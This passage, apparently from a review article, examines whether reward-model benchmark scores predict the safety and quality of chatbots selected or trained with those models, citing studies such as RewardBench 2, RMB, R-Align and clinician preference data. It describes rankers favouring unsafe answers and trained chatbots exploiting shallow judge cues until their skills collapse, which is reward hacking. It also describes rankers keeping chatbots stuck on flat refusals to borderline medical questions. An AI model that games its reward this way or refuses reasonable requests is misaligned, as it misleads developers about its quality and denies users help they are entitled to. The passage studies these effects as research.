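With $p = 1\%$, this probability is 63% for 100 responses and 99% for 500. Even when safe and unsafe scores overlap, the ranker becomes almost certain to pick an unsafe response as the number of responses grows, if the unsafe scores spread further upwards. In the paper's simulated example, safe responses have an average score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while the unsafe ones that pass the filter average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The ranker orders 72% of safe–unsafe pairs correctly, and only one in forty of the responses that pass the filter is unsafe, but with 8,192 responses it picks an unsafe one 99.96%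 of the time.

Accuracy can still be useful despite these results. On RewardBench's Safety pairs, a helpfulness model from the Peking University group scored well below chance and an older Skywork model scored above 90%, so a reader who chose between them by accuracy would probably have picked the safer one. But these two models are very different, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether a ranker with 94% accuracy is a safer choice than one with 92%.

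The team also tried a selection method that limits how far the final choice can depart from a random pick among the responses that passed the filter. With the Peking University model, this kept the rate of harmful choices closer to the random baseline. With Skywork's model, 8.7% of choices were harmful, compared with 6.8% when the top-scoring response was always chosen. Limiting the ranker's influence in this way reduces the damage from a bad ranker but also loses some of the benefit of a good one.

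### Do benchmark scores predict best-of-N results?

The largest test of this question is in RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring responses. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and general chat. Across the models, the correlation between the average benchmark score and the average result on these tests was 0.87.

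That is a strong correlation, though part of it comes from the wide range in the rankers' quality. The team had deliberately trained some on reversed preferences to get bad ones. The paper gives individual results for 17 of the rankers, and the correlation calculated from these is 0.92. Without the three that score very badly, it falls to 0.66. The benchmark is reliable for separating good rankers from broken ones, but less reliable for choosing among good ones, which is what most developers need it for.

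The choice of chatbot also strengthened the result. When the team tried stronger chatbots, too many of the 16 responses were right, so the choice of ranker made less difference. More importantly, none of the seven tests measured harm. A ranker can be excellent at picking the correct answer to a mathematics problem and still rank disguised poison recipes too highly.

RMB did include a safety test. Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among five responses, then compared the results with the models' benchmark rankings. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a set of prompts requesting dangerous or illegal content. They report that RMB's rankings correlated positively with the results, and that rankings based on its lists of responses generally predicted the results better than those based on its pairs. RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly with the results.

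It makes sense that lists predict better, because passing a list is much like choosing a good response in best-of-N sampling. Rankers with similar accuracy on pairs can differ widely on lists. On RMB's harmlessness set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores half a point higher than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on pairs but 8.5 points lower on lists.

But the evidence is limited. The comparison left out chat models used as judges, and RMB's leaderboard has only about eight ordinary reward models. With eight models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. The team that ran the comparison also built the benchmark that came out ahead.

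### From ranking to training

Reinforcement learning is harder to predict than best-of-N because the chatbot changes as it learns and soon produces responses unlike those in any test set. The best-known early study is now mainly of historical interest. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true human preference and the other nine as imperfect rankers.

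Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. The correlations between accuracy on safety pairs and results on safety prompts were 0.69 and 0.53. Rankers with similar accuracies could still lead to quite different results. Accuracy on RewardBench's deliberately tricky chat pairs predicted the safety results about as well as accuracy on safety pairs did, so the safety pairs seem to have added little information.

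Real rankers may show even weaker correlations than these moderate ones. Flipping labels at random produces rankers that differ mainly in how noisy they are, whereas real rankers also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make, as A and B do. The "safety" result was also a score from another reward model, not a count of harmful responses.

Wen and colleagues also varied which responses went into the test pairs. The most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and one of the best responses with a middling one for reinforcement learning. This is probably because reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot further, so it matters more whether the ranker can tell good responses from very good ones. A benchmark that pairs refusals with blatantly harmful responses tests neither distinction well.

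#### Seventeen training runs

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B by reinforcement learning. Before this training it averaged 54.1 on nine tests, again of general skills. The table gives the range of results for each group of reward models. (The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so only figures within a column are comparable.)

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
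|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu, poor scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the top row, the rankers' benchmark scores differ by 19 points, but the chatbots trained with them differ by barely one point. The chatbot trained with the ranker that scored 49.8 was slightly better than the one trained with the ranker that scored 68.7. A very bad ranker did harm, but above a modest level, higher benchmark scores brought no further gain.

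The three rankers built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in best-of-16, yet the chatbots trained with them hardly improved. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a difference in lineage, since the ranker and the chatbot started from differently tuned models. The gap remained when they changed a training setting. Without the three poor rankers, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is −0.72. Lineage and score go together in this small sample, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Still, a developer who took the top ranker from the leaderboard would have made a bad choice.

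Each run's published result comes from its best checkpoint, so a chatbot that improved and then collapsed would look the same as one that stayed good. The experiment therefore can't provide much evidence about over-optimisation.

#### Scores that are too close together

Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, but reinforcement learning doesn't. Suppose a chatbot gives a safe response with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ and a harmful one otherwise, and the ranker scores them $r_s$ and $r_h$. The average reward rises with $\theta$ at the rate

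$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[p\,r_s + (1-p)\,r_h\big] = p(1-p)(r_s - r_h),$$

and the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)(r_s-r_h)^2$. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, the ranker has the order right, but at $p = 0.5$ the slope is only 0.005. With scores of 1 and 0 it is 0.25, so the chatbot learns 50 times as fast.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this holds more generally. When a reward model gives a chatbot's responses nearly equal scores, the training gradient is almost zero and progress is slow, however accurate the reward model is. A less accurate one that spreads its scores more widely can therefore train the chatbot faster, but the chatbot also learns the reward model's mistakes faster, which matters if they concern safety. A higher learning rate can make up for small score differences if they are equally small on all prompts, but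 not if they are small on some prompts and large on others.

The variance depends on the chatbot as well as the ranker. A guard model may separate refusals from blatant harm by a wide margin and still give nearly the same probability to every response from a chatbot that never produces blatant harm. Benchmark pairs can therefore mislead, because their responses come from other models.

#### Mistakes that don't matter, and some that help

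*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines which ranking mistakes affect training. Training generally makes a response more common only if it scores above the chatbot's current average. If that average is 0.6 and a ranker scores a harmful response 0.3 and a safe one 0.2, the ranker has the pair in the wrong order, but training will tend to make both responses rarer.

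The paper also shows that a correct score can slow training. In one simulation, the best response earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at the start, the chatbot settles on it and takes a long time to move on. Wrongly scoring it −1 lets the chatbot go straight to the best response. In a safety setting, the mediocre response might be a flat refusal to a borderline medical question, and the best one a careful answer. A ranker that orders the two correctly could keep the chatbot refusing for a long time. But wrongly giving refusals a low score would be dangerous for requests that should be refused.

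The team used this analysis to build a "harm-aware" accuracy, where "harm" means harm to training rather than harmful content. It does not penalize a mistake if the worse response scores below the chatbot's average. To test it, they trained four small language models with 13 reward models, three times each, on general prompts. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. ArmoRM's scores served as the measure of "true" quality, and results were similar with a GPT model as the judge. Predicting a ranker's effect on training therefore remained an unsolved problem in 2026, even with a measure designed for it.

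#### Right choices for wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of two almost equally accurate rankers with opposite effects. The rankers, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were both language models that explain their judgement before choosing a response, and their accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The team used each ranker to train the same chatbot, Qwen3-8B, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. The chatbot kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but its results on tests of general skills collapsed with RRM-32B.

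The judges also differed in how often they had sound reasons for their correct choices. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check the explanation given for each one. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices lacked a sound explanation, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's, and the gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks. In the paper's example, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A chatbot trained with such a judge may learn to write bullet points. Safety rankers often take a similar shortcut, preferring a reply because it contains an apology.

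With only two judges, the experiment can't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse, and a model's written explanation may not reflect how it chose. The experiment does show that a collapse can happen even when the reward is rising and the benchmark score is good. Testing for particular weaknesses may be more useful than comparing average scores. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations predict the quality of the trained chatbot better than average scores do.

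### Preferred answers that are still unsafe

When the judges are human experts, a chatbot can also win comparisons without being safe. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on qualities including harmlessness, and the paper counts a rating of −1 or lower as a failure.

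The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%. Across the 12 models in the paper's table, the correlation between preference and failure rate is about −0.06, so preference barely predicts how often a model fails. The paper prints −0.61 beside its chart of the same data, but that value doesn't match the table. The models answered different mixes of questions, and some got more of the hard cases with medical images, so the failure rates aren't a fair ranking of the models' safety.

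The comparisons in which the same clinician chose an answer and rated both are better evidence. Elhassan and colleagues found that the chosen answer was less harmless than the other in only 4.0% of these cases, and no more harmless in 46.0%. Most of that 46.0% are ties, in which there was no difference in harmlessness for the vote to reflect, though Elhassan and colleagues read the figure as a sign that many votes carry no safety information. When the ratings differed, the clinicians chose the more harmless answer in 54 of every 58 cases, or 93%.

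The favourite model fails so often partly because a comparison only shows which answer is better, not whether either is good enough. If both answers recommend a dangerous dose, one of them still wins. Clinicians also cared about length, clarity and completeness, which together predicted their choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

These were votes on general quality, so the study doesn't show that a ranker trained on safety labels would make the same mistakes. It does give reason not to use a general reward model or leaderboard as a measure of safety. Safety labels would remove the influence of clarity and completeness if annotators follow their instructions, but the answer that wins a safety comparison can still be unsafe. Finding out how often a system gives harmful answers requires rating its own answers one at a time.
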